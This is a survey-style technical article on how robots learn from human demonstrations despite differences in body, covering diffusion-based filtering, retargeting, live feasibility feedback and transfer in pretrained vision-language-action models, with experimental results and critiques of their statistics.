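For example, a person can pick up a frying pan from above or from the side, but this robot can only do it from above. With a little noise added, the classifier can't distinguish human grasps from above from the robot's own, so the robot can learn fine motion from them as well as roughly where to move. The classifier still recognises grasps from the side as human until much more noise is added, so the robot learns only roughly where to move from those.

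The policy generates only eight actions at a time, so a single training example rarely contains the order of the steps. Together, the examples can still preserve that order, because each one pairs a scene with a rough direction of motion. For instance, if the hand is holding the mug, the motion is toward the rack.

### Results with 100 human demonstrations and five from the robot

Pace and colleagues tested their method, X-Diffusion, on a seven-joint Franka arm. The five tasks were closing a drawer, moving a frying pan to a plate, pushing a plate between a fork and a knife, hanging a mug on a rack, and standing a bottle upright. Over ten trials per task, X-Diffusion's average success rate was 16% higher than the best alternative's.

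Two of the alternatives used *co-training*, which trains one policy on both human and robot data, and they included every human demonstration. Another used a policy trained on human demonstrations for the first 60% of the noise removal and one trained on robot demonstrations for the rest. One of the co-training methods did worse than a policy trained on the five robot demonstrations alone, and the other two methods did only a little better. The resulting policies often attempted motions that only people could do, such as grasping the plate or the pan from the side.

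Pace and colleagues also compared four versions of the same policy on three tasks. For one version, they replayed every human demonstration on the robot and removed the failures by hand, which filters out whole demonstrations, like the methods in the previous section.

| Training data | Mug on rack | Pan to plate | Push plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 5/10 | 4/10 | 4/10 |
| Robot and all human demonstrations | 6/10 | 5/10 | 2/10 |
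| Robot and human demonstrations that worked on replay | 8/10 | 6/10 | 6/10 |
| X-Diffusion | 10/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 |

Adding all the human demonstrations did not improve the policy overall, which succeeded in 13 of 30 trials with or without them. The evidence that they hurt performance is weaker. The policy had two fewer successes at pushing the plate when it used them, but that could be chance, and in the comparison with other methods, every method that used human data beat the robot-only policy at this task.

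Filtering raised the total to 20 successes, and X-Diffusion raised it to 27. Pace and colleagues conclude that X-Diffusion can extract useful information even from infeasible demonstrations. But the two versions also treat the feasible demonstrations differently, since the filtered version learns fine motion from every remaining human action, while X-Diffusion learns it only from actions that closely resemble the robot's. Training X-Diffusion on the filtered demonstrations alone would show how much the infeasible ones contribute.

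The bottle was the hardest task. X-Diffusion succeeded in 20% of attempts, the robot-only policy in 10% and the other methods in none. People had moved much faster than the robot, and converting their hand motion often introduced errors. The classifier easily recognised these actions as human, so X-Diffusion made little use of them. This kept them from harming the policy, but left the robot with little more than its own five demonstrations to learn from. *ImMimic* addresses differences in speed by matching hand poses to robot demonstrations with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one recording until it lines up with another.

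### Large differences aren't always the important ones

Noise separates differences by size, not by whether they reflect what the demonstrator wanted or how they did it. The routes around and over the stack of books might be half a metre apart. A classifier could then recognise the route around even under heavy noise, so X-Diffusion would use that route only at noise levels where the position of the gap on the shelf is also hard to make out.

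The opposite can happen when someone carries a full cup. Keeping the cup level may be the main thing the demonstration is meant to teach, but noise quickly hides a tilt of a few degrees. If something else, such as speed, marks the motion as human, the robot has to learn this from its own few demonstrations.

Like EF-GAIfO's weights, the classifier's output depends on what the robot has already done. It may label an approach to the mug as human, even though the robot could perform it, because none of the five robot demonstrations contains it. More varied robot demonstrations would help, but the method is meant to reduce the need for them.

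Sometimes the fine motion is the useful part of a demonstration. Wei and colleagues had a robot sort red and blue blocks into two bins, using 50 correct demonstrations and 200 in which the bins were swapped. They used the swapped demonstrations only at *low* noise levels, so the robot learned from them how to grasp and place blocks but not which bin to choose. It put 93% of about 800 blocks in the correct bin, compared with 61% for a policy trained without the swapped demonstrations and 23% for one trained on both sets in the ordinary way. The useful noise levels therefore depend on what is wrong with the demonstration.

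The method also helped when the additional recordings came from many other robots. Given 35 demonstrations of building a block tower, a policy that used the other recordings only at selected noise levels built towers 33% higher on average than one trained on the ordinary mixture, and up to 84% higher than one trained on the 35 demonstrations alone. In a table-clearing task, the additional recordings helped less when the robot had 150 demonstrations of its own instead of 50. Wei and colleagues note that their method does not yet handle differences in what the camera sees. Human videos therefore still need a step like the first one in X-Diffusion, which makes hands and grippers look alike.

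### One gripper in place of two hands

X-Diffusion compares human and robot actions directly, which is difficult when one human action corresponds to several robot actions. Someone hanging up a cloth can lift two corners at once, but a robot with one gripper has no single action with the same result. In 2023, Salhotra, Liu and Sukhatme, in *Learning Robot Manipulation from Cross-Morphology Demonstration*, set aside the demonstrator's actions and searched for robot actions that would bring the objects to the same final state. Their method, MAIL, works as follows:

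1. The demonstrations record only the state of the objects. A cloth, for example, is a grid of 6,400 points.
2. A simulated robot with one gripper picks up the cloth and puts it down at random. A network learns from this to predict how each point moves.
3. A sampling search like Demo-JEPA's uses the network's predictions to look for the series of robot actions that brings the cloth closest to its demonstrated final state.
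4. The robot carries out the best series in the full simulator, which produces a new demonstration for its own body.
5. The robot uses these new demonstrations and further practice to learn a policy that works from camera images.

The search minimises ‖s_goal − s_H‖², the squared distance between the demonstrated final state, s_goal, and the predicted state after the robot's last action, s_H. The network makes the search practical because it runs about 50 times as fast as the simulator. However, its error is 0.17 metres for a cloth movement of 0.67 metres, so the final training uses the simulator.

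Salhotra and colleagues scored results on a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 is the best possible outcome. The original two-gripper demonstrations of hanging up a cloth averaged 0.74, and the converted ones averaged 0.50. The final policy did slightly better than the original demonstrations. It learned, for example, to spread the cloth out after hanging it, which no demonstration had shown. MAIL outperformed the other methods by up to 24%. On a real arm, it scored 0.82 at folding and hung the cloth fully spread in 8 of 10 attempts.

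Converting the demonstrations raised the score of GAIfO, an imitation method that uses only states, from −0.06 to 0.36. But MAIL did not learn the tasks from demonstrations alone, because its final step also uses a reward that the researchers wrote for each task. All 100 demonstrations came from scripted agents in simulation, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with demonstrations from human hands.

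The method also requires that the robot can reach the demonstrated final state. Salhotra and colleagues give the example of a flimsy bag with two handles, which may take two grippers to hold open. If the robot can't reach the final state, the search returns the nearest state it can find, and a nearly open bag may be useless.

*X-Sim* (Dan, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) starts from videos of real people. It reconstructs the scene in simulation and rewards a simulated robot for moving the objects as the person did. It then uses the resulting policy to train a diffusion policy that works from camera images. Like the reward of Lum and colleagues, this one depends on the objects' whole path, which the robot may be unable to reproduce. For instance, one gripper usually can't keep a cloth flat while lifting it, the way two hands can.

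### Converting hand motion into gripper motion

Retargeting keeps more of the person's motion and converts it pose by pose. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *EasyMimic*, describe a simple set of rules for a gripper with two jaws. The midpoint between a thumb joint and the index finger's knuckle gives the gripper's position, because this point stays fairly steady while the fingertips move. A plane through five points on the thumb and index finger gives its orientation. The opening of the gripper is

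g = (d − d_min) / (d_max − d_min),

cut off at 0 and 1, where d is the distance between the two fingertips. If 2 cm means closed and 10 cm means open, fingertips 6 cm apart leave the gripper half open.

Zhang and colleagues used an arm with five joints, which could not hold its gripper at every angle a human hand can. They solved this part of the mismatch by adding a sixth joint. Their complete system costs less than $300.

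In one study, researchers recorded 100 human videos in 8 to 15 minutes and 20 robot demonstrations in 10 to 40 minutes for each of four tabletop tasks. They then trained a vision-language-action model, which had already undergone large-scale pretraining, on the videos and a small amount of robot data. The model scored 0.88 on average, with half-finished attempts earning half a point. When trained without the videos, it scored 0.26 with ten robot demonstrations and 0.51 with twenty.

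This is a much larger gain than unselected human data brought in Pace and colleagues' tests. The tasks may partly explain the difference, since a gripper can pick up a toy duck or a block much as a hand does. The training method also mattered. On three of the tasks, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.60 without proper conversion of the hand motion, to 0.40 when the hands in the videos were not covered in random colours, and to 0.47 when the model used the same output layers for human and robot actions. With separate layers, the part of the model that controls the robot never has to reproduce a human action.

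### Grasps that no simple rule can convert

Rules based on the thumb and index finger rely on people pinching objects. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CosmoH2G* that when people held objects however they liked, rule-based retargeting failed even to pick the objects up. When someone wraps their whole hand around an object, for example, the midpoint between the thumb and index fingertips may be a poor place for a gripper to grasp it.

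Zhao and colleagues replaced the rules with paired examples. A person moved an object by hand, often turning it or flipping it over, and then repeated the movement with a handheld gripper, copying the contact area and orientation as closely as possible. The dataset contains 6,189 such episodes with 1,254 objects.

A network trained on these pairs predicts how the gripper should hold the object at the start and at the end, and then how its orientation should change in between. The gripper's position comes from the area where the hand touched the object. The system then adjusts it so that the gripper doesn't intersect the object and the arm stays within its joint limits.

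Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 186 pick-and-place cases with 40 unfamiliar objects. It succeeded in 84% of cases in simulation and 70% on a real robot, compared with 77% and 60% for the best alternative, retrained on the same dataset. When geometric rules supplied the orientation as well as the position, success in simulation dropped to 67%, so the paired examples were most useful for orientation. On the real robot, objects sometimes slipped during large turns, and the system doesn't check for such errors while it moves.

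The dataset can include a pair only if a person using a gripper can do the task. It therefore contains gripper versions of many hand movements, but no examples of what to do when a gripper cannot produce the same result.

### The humanoid that couldn't hug

Even a humanoid robot's proportions can make it impossible to copy a person's motion. *HumiMimic* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) took 1,200 videos of two people interacting and replaced one person in each with a humanoid robot. The method tries to preserve the directions and distances between the two bodies. It gives more weight to joints close to the other person and to those that matter most for the type of interaction. In a handshake, for example, the hand's position should count for more than the knee's.

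Le and colleagues measured how well each method preserved contact, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and unintended contacts. Their method scored 82 on the Unitree R1 robot and 78 on the HighTorque Mini-hi robot. Simple scaling of the human pose scored 14 and 11, and the best alternative for each robot scored 75 and 62.

The R1 could hug its partner in simulation, and it also hugged a real person, although it followed a fixed sequence and did not respond to that person's movements. The Mini-hi could not hug its partner in simulation with any choice of joint angles, because its shoulders were too broad and its arms too short. A robot that had inferred the intent "greet this person warmly" could offer a handshake instead, but retargeting does not represent the purpose of the hug, so it can't choose a substitute.

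### What each approach keeps

The approaches differ in which parts of a demonstration they keep, and this determines how they go wrong.

| Approach | What it keeps | Data needed for the robot | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Diffusion | Rough motion, and fine motion that resembles the robot's | Five demonstrations per task | It may ignore feasible motions that the robot's demonstrations don't include |
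| MAIL | The final state of the objects | Simulated practice for each task | It ignores preferences about how to get there |
| EasyMimic | The hand's path, orientation and opening | 10 to 20 demonstrations per task | It may convert a good human grasp into a poor gripper grasp |
| CosmoH2G | The contact area and changes in orientation | Thousands of recordings with a handheld gripper, shared between tasks | It has no examples of tasks that a gripper can't do |
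| HumiMimic | Spacing and contact between two bodies | The robot's dimensions, and simulated practice before real use | It may return a similar pose that misses the purpose |

In the bookshelf example, retargeting would send the three-joint arm towards positions beside the stack that it can't reach. MAIL's search could find the route over the stack, because only the book's final position counts. But it would choose the same route even if the book had to stay low, unless the search included a penalty for lifting the book that was inferred from the demonstrations.

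## Should people demonstrate within the robot's limits?

A filter can only select from existing recordings. If it discards 40 of the 48 bookshelf recordings, someone has to make more. A demonstrator who knew that the three-joint arm can only go over the stack could have gone over it from the start. Several recent systems therefore signal the robot's limits to people while they demonstrate, usually by vibrating a handle or showing a virtual robot that copies their movements.

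### Why hand-held grippers allow impossible motions

When a person demonstrates a task by steering a real robot, every recorded motion is one the robot has made. Hand-held grippers remove this restriction. *Kinematic Interface for the Wild* (2026) describes the usual design, a printed two-jawed gripper with a wide-angle camera at the wrist. Software later works out from the video how the gripper moved and how far its jaws opened. The jaws can match the robot's, but they are moved by a human arm, which can move faster than the robot's motors allow, reach beyond the robot's workspace, or approach an object from an angle that would require a robot joint to bend past its limit.

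People can record demonstrations faster by hand than by steering a robot. *FOMI* (2026) compares the two methods using the same device. In 90 minutes of active work per task, three operators picked up a fragile chip 198 times by hand and 65 times through the robot, and inserted a tube 159 times by hand and 67 times through the robot. However, *EgoGuide* (2026) warns that policies sometimes need more than five times as many hand-held demonstrations as robot-steered ones for comparable success, which would more than cancel this advantage. It attributes the problem mainly to poor coverage of the task and a limited camera view, so warning people when the robot can't reproduce a motion would solve only part of it.

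### How FABCO scores a movement

*Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* presents FABCO, which adds live feedback to behavioural cloning from observation. The robot first follows random paths through its workspace, and two networks learn from the results. FABCO then scores each step of a demonstration as follows:

1. An inverse dynamics model proposes the command that would move the robot from the current demonstrated pose to the next one.
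2. A forward dynamics model predicts the pose that this command would actually produce.
3. The score compares the predicted pose with the demonstrated one.

The formula is

f = (1/6) Σ exp(−|p̂ᵢ − pᵢ| / σ),

where pᵢ is one of the six numbers that describe the gripper's next position and orientation, p̂ᵢ is the prediction for it, and σ sets how quickly the score falls. Each step starts afresh from the demonstrated pose, so errors don't build up as they do in Cao and Sadigh's score. Averaging has a drawback, though. If the robot can match five of the numbers perfectly and the sixth not at all, the score is still 0.83.

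During each demonstration, motors in the handle vibrate when the score is low, and vibrate harder as it falls. Afterwards, a screen shows the demonstrator the path coloured by feasibility, both overall and for each of the six numbers.

Training then ignores every step that scores below 0.7, and ignores the whole demonstration if ten steps in a row score that low. According to the published formula, the handle vibrates only when the score drops to 0.3 or less. Someone relying on vibration alone could therefore get no warning about many movements that the robot won't learn from.

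### Feedback or weighting?

Fifteen people tested FABCO on two tasks. In one, they moved a peg from one vial to another around an obstacle, without leaving the robot's workspace. In the other, they traced a circle five times, which tempted them to exceed the robot's speed limit. Everyone first demonstrated without feedback. Then they demonstrated again in one of three conditions, with five people each: visual feedback, vibration or both. Each person's demonstrations trained separate policies for a real arm.

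| Feedback during demonstrations | Peg success | Circle success |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no weighting | 0% | 26.7% |
| Visual | 78% | 60% |
| Vibration | 66% | 80% |
| Both | 90% | 88% |

The abstract reports an improvement of more than 3.2 times. This fits the circle task, where 88% is 3.3 times 26.7%. The peg task has no ratio because its baseline is zero. The baseline is zero partly because leaving the workspace counted as failure, and many unguided demonstrations left it.

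Weighting made almost no difference when the policies learned from all the demonstrations by the group that had both kinds of feedback. Without weighting, the policies still succeeded in 88% of trials on each task, so nearly all of the improvement came from the second, guided round of demonstrations. Weighting mattered much more when the policies learned from only the first half of those demonstrations, raising success from 32% to 76% with the peg and from 36% to 64% with the circle. That half provided less data, and the data was worse because people were still adjusting to the feedback.

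The fixed order is a weakness, since people had more practice by the time they received feedback. An earlier experiment in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2025) suggests that practice alone doesn't explain the gain. Without feedback, feasibility stayed low throughout 50 demonstrations of putting a pipette into a vial. That experiment also separated the effects of feedback and weighting more clearly. The table shows average success across the experiment's four participants, with 30 trials per person in each cell.

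| | No weighting | Weighting |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 47% | 63% |
| Visual feedback | 85% | 93% |

Feedback alone raised the average success rate by 38 percentage points, and weighting alone raised it by 16, but results varied widely between participants. One participant's policies succeeded at least 87% of the time under every condition, while another's went from 20% with neither feedback nor weighting to 90% with both.

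High feasibility alone didn't ensure that a policy would succeed. In the peg task, the vibration group's demonstrations scored higher on feasibility than those of the other two groups, but the policies trained on them succeeded least often. Those demonstrations also varied more from one another, which probably made them harder to learn from.

### FeasibleCap's checks on a phone

FABCO needs data from the robot before anyone can demonstrate. The pipette experiment took about two and a half hours of robot movement. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FeasibleCap*, avoid this by calculating feasibility from the robot's published dimensions and joint limits. They attach an iPhone to a hand-held gripper, and 60 times a second the phone checks whether:

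- some set of joint angles would put the robot's gripper in this pose;
- every joint could turn fast enough to keep up;
- the arm would avoid hitting itself.

The screen shows a transparent robot arm over the camera image. The arm turns yellow near a limit and red beyond it, and the phone vibrates. The collision check covers only the robot's own parts, so the virtual arm could pass through a stack of books without a warning. *ARCap* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier headset system that scans the surroundings in advance and warns the wearer when the virtual robot touches them.

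Yin and colleagues replayed ten demonstrations per task and condition on a real seven-joint arm.

| Task | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bin | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| Toss a block into a bin | 6/10 | 2/10 |

Ten trials are too few to show much. If guidance had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one for tossing would still occur about 17% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. For both tasks together (16 successes out of 20 with guidance, 10 out of 20 without), the figure is about 10%. The results are encouraging and fit those of the other systems, but they aren't conclusive.

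The checks also flag many motions that don't make the replay fail. In the unguided block demonstrations, 83% of the frames broke at least one limit, yet eight of the ten replays succeeded. The replay software limited the gripper's speed, so the arm may have performed some fast motions more slowly. Guidance reduced the share of flagged frames to 14%. In tossing, the remaining failures came from the flick of the wrist that releases the block, which lasts only a frame or two, too short for anyone to react to a vibration.

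### Do people learn the limits?

Telling people the limits in words seems to help little. Takahashi and colleagues told participants the robot's range and speed beforehand and asked them to stay within both, but feasibility stayed low until participants could see their scores.

*ARMADA* (Nechyporenko, Hoque and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on what people remember from feedback. Fifteen people wearing a headset used their bare hands to pull out a tissue, put a soft toy in a box and wipe a table. They did each task first without feedback, then while watching a virtual robot follow their hands, and finally with the virtual robot hidden again. The researchers replayed every recording on real arms. Averaged over the tasks, the replays succeeded 1.3% of the time before feedback, 71.1% with it and 33.3% after it was removed.

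Some of the rise from 1.3% to 33.3% may come from a change in instructions rather than from learning. Participants were free to move naturally in the first round, but in the other two they were asked to make the virtual robot do the task. The fall from 71.1% to 33.3% is easier to interpret because the instructions stayed the same. People lost more than half of the benefit as soon as the virtual robot disappeared, although some of this loss probably came from aiming the gripper less precisely, not from forgetting the robot's limits. The last round followed immediately, so it didn't test what people would remember a week later.

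Experience may not remove the need for feedback either. Chen and colleagues demonstrated moving a ball among obstacles, using both their feedback system and an earlier system without feedback. They knew both systems well, but the policy trained on their data from the feedback system succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 25% for the earlier system. With data from first-time users, the success rates were 60% and 0%. The feedback system also showed people what the robot's camera could see, so knowledge of the robot's limits accounts for only some of the difference.

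### The cost of slowing down

People slow down when they can see the robot. In *RUMI* (Avdiu, Bien and colleagues, 2026), five people moved a box with and without two aids, a virtual robot and help with the starting position. The number of recordings that broke a joint speed limit fell from 29 of 50 without the aids to 11 of 50 with both, and the number that broke a joint angle limit fell from 16 to 3. Average hand speed also fell, apparently because people waited for the virtual robot to catch up.

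The extra attention can be tiring. In FABCO's circle task, people who received only vibration feedback reported significantly more effort and frustration than the other groups, but most of those who had both vibration and a screen found vibration more useful. Yin and colleagues mention that collection was slower at first, though their operators adapted within a few trials. Guided collection can still be faster than using a real robot. In *ARMimic* (2025), recording with a virtual robot took about half as long as steering a real one.

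People may not need to slow their demonstrations to stay within a robot's speed limits. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee et al., 2026), people folded a towel at their natural pace with a hand-held gripper. The resulting policy folded the towel in 4 of 30 trials with a standard controller, and in 29 of 30 with a controller that follows the same path but slows down wherever a speed, acceleration or torque limit requires it.

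Fast demonstrations can also be useful. When Moon and colleagues retimed all their cup-stacking demonstrations to the pace of the quickest quarter, the robot needed 3.5 seconds instead of 6.0 and succeeded just as often. If every demonstrator had slowed down to suit a slow robot, it would have had no faster pace to learn from. But a better controller can't extend an arm's reach, and a toss may fail if the robot slows it down.

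### Using the data on another robot

Guidance fits the data to one robot, which could make the data less useful for others. Yin and colleagues tested this with the arm from their main experiment, a Realman RM75, and a Franka arm.

| Guidance based on | Replayed on | Success |
|---|---|---|
| RM75 | RM75, real | 8/10 |
| Franka | RM75, real | 7/10 |
| RM75 | Franka, simulated | 8/10 |

The results show no large loss, but with only ten trials they can't rule one out. The 95% interval for the success rate is about 49% to 94% for 8 successes and about 40% to 89% for 7. Both arms also have seven joints and similar workspaces, and an arm with three joints would be a much harder test. The comparison had no unguided group, so we can't tell whether guidance for the wrong arm is better than none.

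*HandUMI* (2026) shows that filtering demonstrations for one arm can exclude recordings that other arms could accept. Three operators folded towels with hand-held grippers, without live guidance. The researchers then dropped 79 of the 641 recordings because one joint of their PiPER arms would have had to swing too far. In simulation, each of six other types of arm could accept between 64 and 79 of the dropped recordings. Those recordings still exist for anyone with a different arm because the filter ran afterwards. They would not exist if a live warning had stopped the operators from making those motions.

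Combining both kinds of demonstration may avoid some of this loss. In *ARMimic*, the robot first learned from demonstrations people made while seeing a virtual robot. Adding recordings of hands alone then improved its policies and helped it handle new colours and cluttered scenes. These recordings weren't tied to one robot, and novices could make them.

### Strategies and preferences that guidance hides

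If a warning sounds whenever the book goes around the stack, the recordings will leave out the shorter route that a seven-joint arm could take.

Guidance also changes what a robot can infer about intent from a demonstration, because it shrinks the demonstrator's choice set, as a restrictive joystick does. Suppose the demonstrator wants to keep the book low but lifts it over the stack to stop the handle vibrating. With the earlier numbers (β = 2 and equal priors), a robot that assumes both routes were available lowers its belief in "keep the book low" from 0.50 to 0.19. If it accounts for the vibration ruling out the route around the stack, its belief stays at 0.50, so it avoids the wrong inference but still hasn't learned that height matters.

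Recording a few demonstrations before switching on the guidance would help. The robot could infer the preference from the unguided recordings and use the guided ones to learn how to move, unless the two conflict, as they do here.

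## Does large-scale pretraining make such priors unnecessary?

Filters, retargeting rules and live warnings all require someone to work out in advance how a person's body differs from a robot's. A vision-language-action model that has already learned many tasks on many robots might learn what to use from a video of human hands without this guidance, much as large language models learned to use kinds of text that smaller ones could not.

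*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with π0.5, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The paper used no special method for learning from people and treated a person as one more type of robot.

### People as one more embodiment

The recipe has five steps:

1. *Record.* People wear a camera on the head and, in most tests, a small one on each wrist, and repeat a task many times. Three of the four main tasks had three hours of recordings each and the fourth had five.
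2. *Track.* Software reconstructs how the head moved and where points on both hands were at each moment.
3. *Convert.* Points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger define the position and orientation of an imaginary gripper. An action is the movement of this gripper relative to where it is now, which is also how the robot's actions are written.
4. *Label.* Short text descriptions divide each recording into subtasks, such as picking up a bottle.
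5. *Fine-tune.* The pretrained model trains further on an equal mix of the human recordings and robot recordings of the most similar task. From both, it learns to predict the next subtask in words and the next stretch of motion.

Each test contained something that only the people had demonstrated.

| Task | Shown only by people | Without human data | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put spice bottles on a rack | This kitchen | 32% | 71% |
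| Tidy a dresser | This bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Put eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows are success rates, the third is the share of items put in the right place, and the last is sorting accuracy. Each result comes from 20 to 40 trials, so the difference between two success rates has a standard error of roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. The gain on the spice rack is too large to be chance, but the gain on the dresser is less certain. The abstract's claim that human data can nearly double performance fits these two tasks better than the other two.

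The egg-sorting task is the clearest case of the robot learning an intent from human videos. White eggs belonged in the left carton and brown ones in the right, but the robot's own data only showed eggs being placed in cartons. Without the human videos, the robot sorted them little better than at random. The final version of the paper, from 2026, adds a task in which the robot sorts tools into a toolbox's two compartments and latches the lids. Kareer and colleagues report that human data raised average progress on this task by 59 percentage points, although the robot had already learned each of the movements elsewhere.

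### How much pretraining is enough?

Kareer and colleagues then compared six models with different pretraining. The first was a vision-language model with no robot training. Four others had learned from 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the combinations of scene and task recorded on the types of robot used in the tests. The sixth had also learned from other types of robot. They fine-tuned one copy of each model with the human recordings and another without them.

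The human recordings brought no benefit at 0 and 25%. At 50%, they still didn't help on the dresser task and may even have made the robot worse (negative transfer). At 75 and 100%, they clearly helped, and data from other types of robot increased the gains further. There were too few trials per point to tell exactly where between 25 and 75% the benefit starts.

Pretraining on more robot data made the human demonstrations usable but did not replace them. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, reports that egg sorting stopped improving at about 60% of the pretraining data without human videos, but kept improving with them. This makes sense, because practice on other tasks can't show the robot which carton somebody wants the white eggs in.

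A better robot policy doesn't fully explain the pattern either. On the dresser task, the model without human data did no better in the new bedroom at 100% than at 75%, yet the gain from human data grew considerably.

Two other explanations are possible. The larger pretraining sets contained more data as well as more varied data, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The equal mix may also have hurt the weaker models, because half of the training examples were human recordings and a model with little pretraining probably needs the robot examples most.

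### Human data against robot data

If a person is just another type of robot, human recordings should be about as useful as recordings from another robot. Kareer and colleagues first compared human recordings with recordings from the target robot. On the egg and dresser tasks, similar amounts of each led to similar results. On the table-clearing task, the target robot's recordings led to a much better result, 65% compared with 25%.

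Kareer and colleagues describe that 25% as the result of human data alone, whereas the 63% in the table above comes from the mixture with robot data. The model fine-tuned without any human data reached 53%. The target robot's own recordings were therefore more useful than the human recordings on this task, but this comparison doesn't measure how much human recordings add to existing robot data.

For the other comparison, they used a different arm, a UR5, to record 400 demonstrations of clearing a table, which took about seven and a half hours. Both these recordings and the three hours of human demonstrations improved on the baseline, but neither matched data from the target robot. The result supports the idea that people can be treated as another embodiment, at least on one task.

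### Choosing the next step or making the motion

Human videos could help a robot choose what to do next, or help it move. On the spice and dresser tasks, one part of the model selects the next subtask and another produces the motion, so Kareer and colleagues could add human data to either part alone. Using human data for both parts worked better than using it for only one.

When only the part that names subtasks was trained on the human data, the motion part did not follow the subtasks reliably. For example, when the subtask was to put a necklace in the jewellery box, the robot sometimes put it in the organiser next to the box. When only the motion part was trained on the human data, the other part kept outputting the subtask of picking up a spice bottle long after the robot had picked one up. On the egg and table tasks, the model produced motion without naming subtasks first, so any benefit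 from the human data must have come through its effect on motion.

This doesn't mean that the robot learned finer movements from people. A robot that moves a white egg to the left carton has chosen where the egg belongs, even if that choice appears only in its motion. The final version of the paper sorts failures into reasoning errors, where the robot attempted the wrong thing, and dexterity errors, where it attempted the right thing but executed it poorly.

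| Task | Reasoning errors, without and with human data | Dexterity errors, without and with human data |
|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | 39%, 6% | 29%, 23% |
| Dresser | 62%, 23% | 12%, 26% |
| Table | 39%, 13% | 61%, 65% |
| Eggs | 52%, 50% | 43%, 15% |

On three of the four tasks, nearly all the improvement came from fewer reasoning errors. Dexterity errors became more common on the dresser task, probably because the robot now got far enough to make them. The exception was egg sorting, where reasoning errors stayed common even though accuracy rose, perhaps because one misplaced egg out of twelve counted as an error. Kareer and colleagues conclude that most of what transfers concerns the meaning of the task and that transferring dexterity remains an open problem.

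So the robot used the human recordings mainly to learn what people wanted, and learned how to move from its own data. Methods with explicit priors are designed to produce the same division, but here it came from training.

### The structure that remains

Physical Intelligence emphasises that the recipe has no explicit mechanism for transfer. It still contains several decisions about how people correspond to robots.

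The imaginary gripper is one of them. It is a simple form of retargeting that keeps the position and angle of the hand and discards the separate movements of the fingers. Similarly, forward motion of the person's head is treated as the robot driving forwards.

The human recordings also contain no commands to open or close the gripper, because it is hard to judge from video how far a hand is open while it holds something. The robot learns all of its gripping from robot data, so human video can't teach it a new way to grip or a human grip that its jaws can't make.

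The text labels supply much of the intent. A method such as inverse reinforcement learning has to infer from the motion alone that someone wants the necklace to end up in the jewellery box. Here a label can specify that goal directly, both in training and when the model generates a label for its next subtask.

The people also performed the tasks in a robot-like way, repeating short episodes, keeping their hands in view and following a set strategy for each task. Reviewers checked the recordings for this and rejected about one in ten. The procedure resembles the guided demonstrations in the previous section, but with instructions instead of a vibrating handle. It removes many strategies that a robot might be unable to copy.

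None of the tasks required the robot to replace a human strategy that it couldn't carry out. A direct test would add recordings of people grasping plates from the side or carrying three cups in one hand, and repeat the comparison at each level of pretraining. If pretraining acts as a feasibility filter, adding these recordings should only slightly reduce the strongest models' performance.

### Do overlapping representations explain the transfer?

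Kareer and colleagues suggest that diverse pretraining leads the model to represent people and robots in similar ways. They averaged the model's internal values for each recording and plotted the averages in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar items close together. Without pretraining, the human and robot recordings formed separate groups. As the pretraining became more diverse, the groups overlapped, and the robot also gained more from human data.

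The overlap could cause the transfer, but more pretraining might also produce both independently. Distinguishing these explanations requires cases where the overlap changes but the transfer doesn't, or the reverse.

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides such a case. It compared a vision-language-action model with a *world-action model*, which learns to predict future video as well as actions. The study trained both on the same robot data and increasing amounts of *egocentric* video, recorded from a person's own viewpoint. It measured the overlap between human and robot representations by dividing the distance between their averages by the spread within each group, so a lower ratio means more overlap. With more human video, the ratio fell in the vision-language-action model but showed no consistent fall at any of the four depths examined in the world-action model. Yet human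 video reduced the error in predicted wrist movement by similar amounts, 20% in the first model and 19% in the second.

Human data can therefore help without this kind of overlap. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts video must distinguish a hand from a gripper, while a model that only predicts actions need not.

Forcing the human and robot representations together doesn't guarantee better performance either. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that penalizes a policy for representing similar human and robot actions differently. Its average success rate was 16.6%, compared with 14.7% for a policy with the same kind of network but no penalty. Both networks compress each image into a single description. The averages are too uncertain to establish a difference between the two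 policies.

However, aligning the right things can matter a great deal. *UniLatent*, described in the comparisons below, trains a model to give images of one robot the same representation as images of another robot in the same pose, and success rises sharply. This may work because the pairs match exactly. Human and robot representations can overlap in a plot while the model still confuses a hand about to grasp with a gripper about to release. To test whether overlap explains their own result, Kareer and colleagues would have to change the overlap directly while keeping pretraining the same.

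### Pretraining on thousands of hours of human video

In Kareer and colleagues' recipe, human data enters only at the end. Other projects now use far more of it, and use it earlier.

Yuan and colleagues had about 1,850 hours of filtered human video and 350 hours of robot data. Using all of the video instead of 1% made the predicted wrist positions more accurate for both types of model and on both robots they tested. The predictions of wrist rotation and fingertip position did not improve consistently. More human video apparently helps a robot learn where to move its hand more than it helps it learn what to do with its fingers. Pace and colleagues built a similar division into X-Diffusion by hand, using noise to hide the fine motion that a robot shouldn't copy.

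The benefit for complete tasks was modest. After further training on robot data, the vision-language-action model's success rate in a simulated kitchen was 43.8% with all the human video and 38.3% with 1% of it. For the world-action model, the figures were 45.4% and 39.6%. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so each difference is only slightly larger than its standard error.

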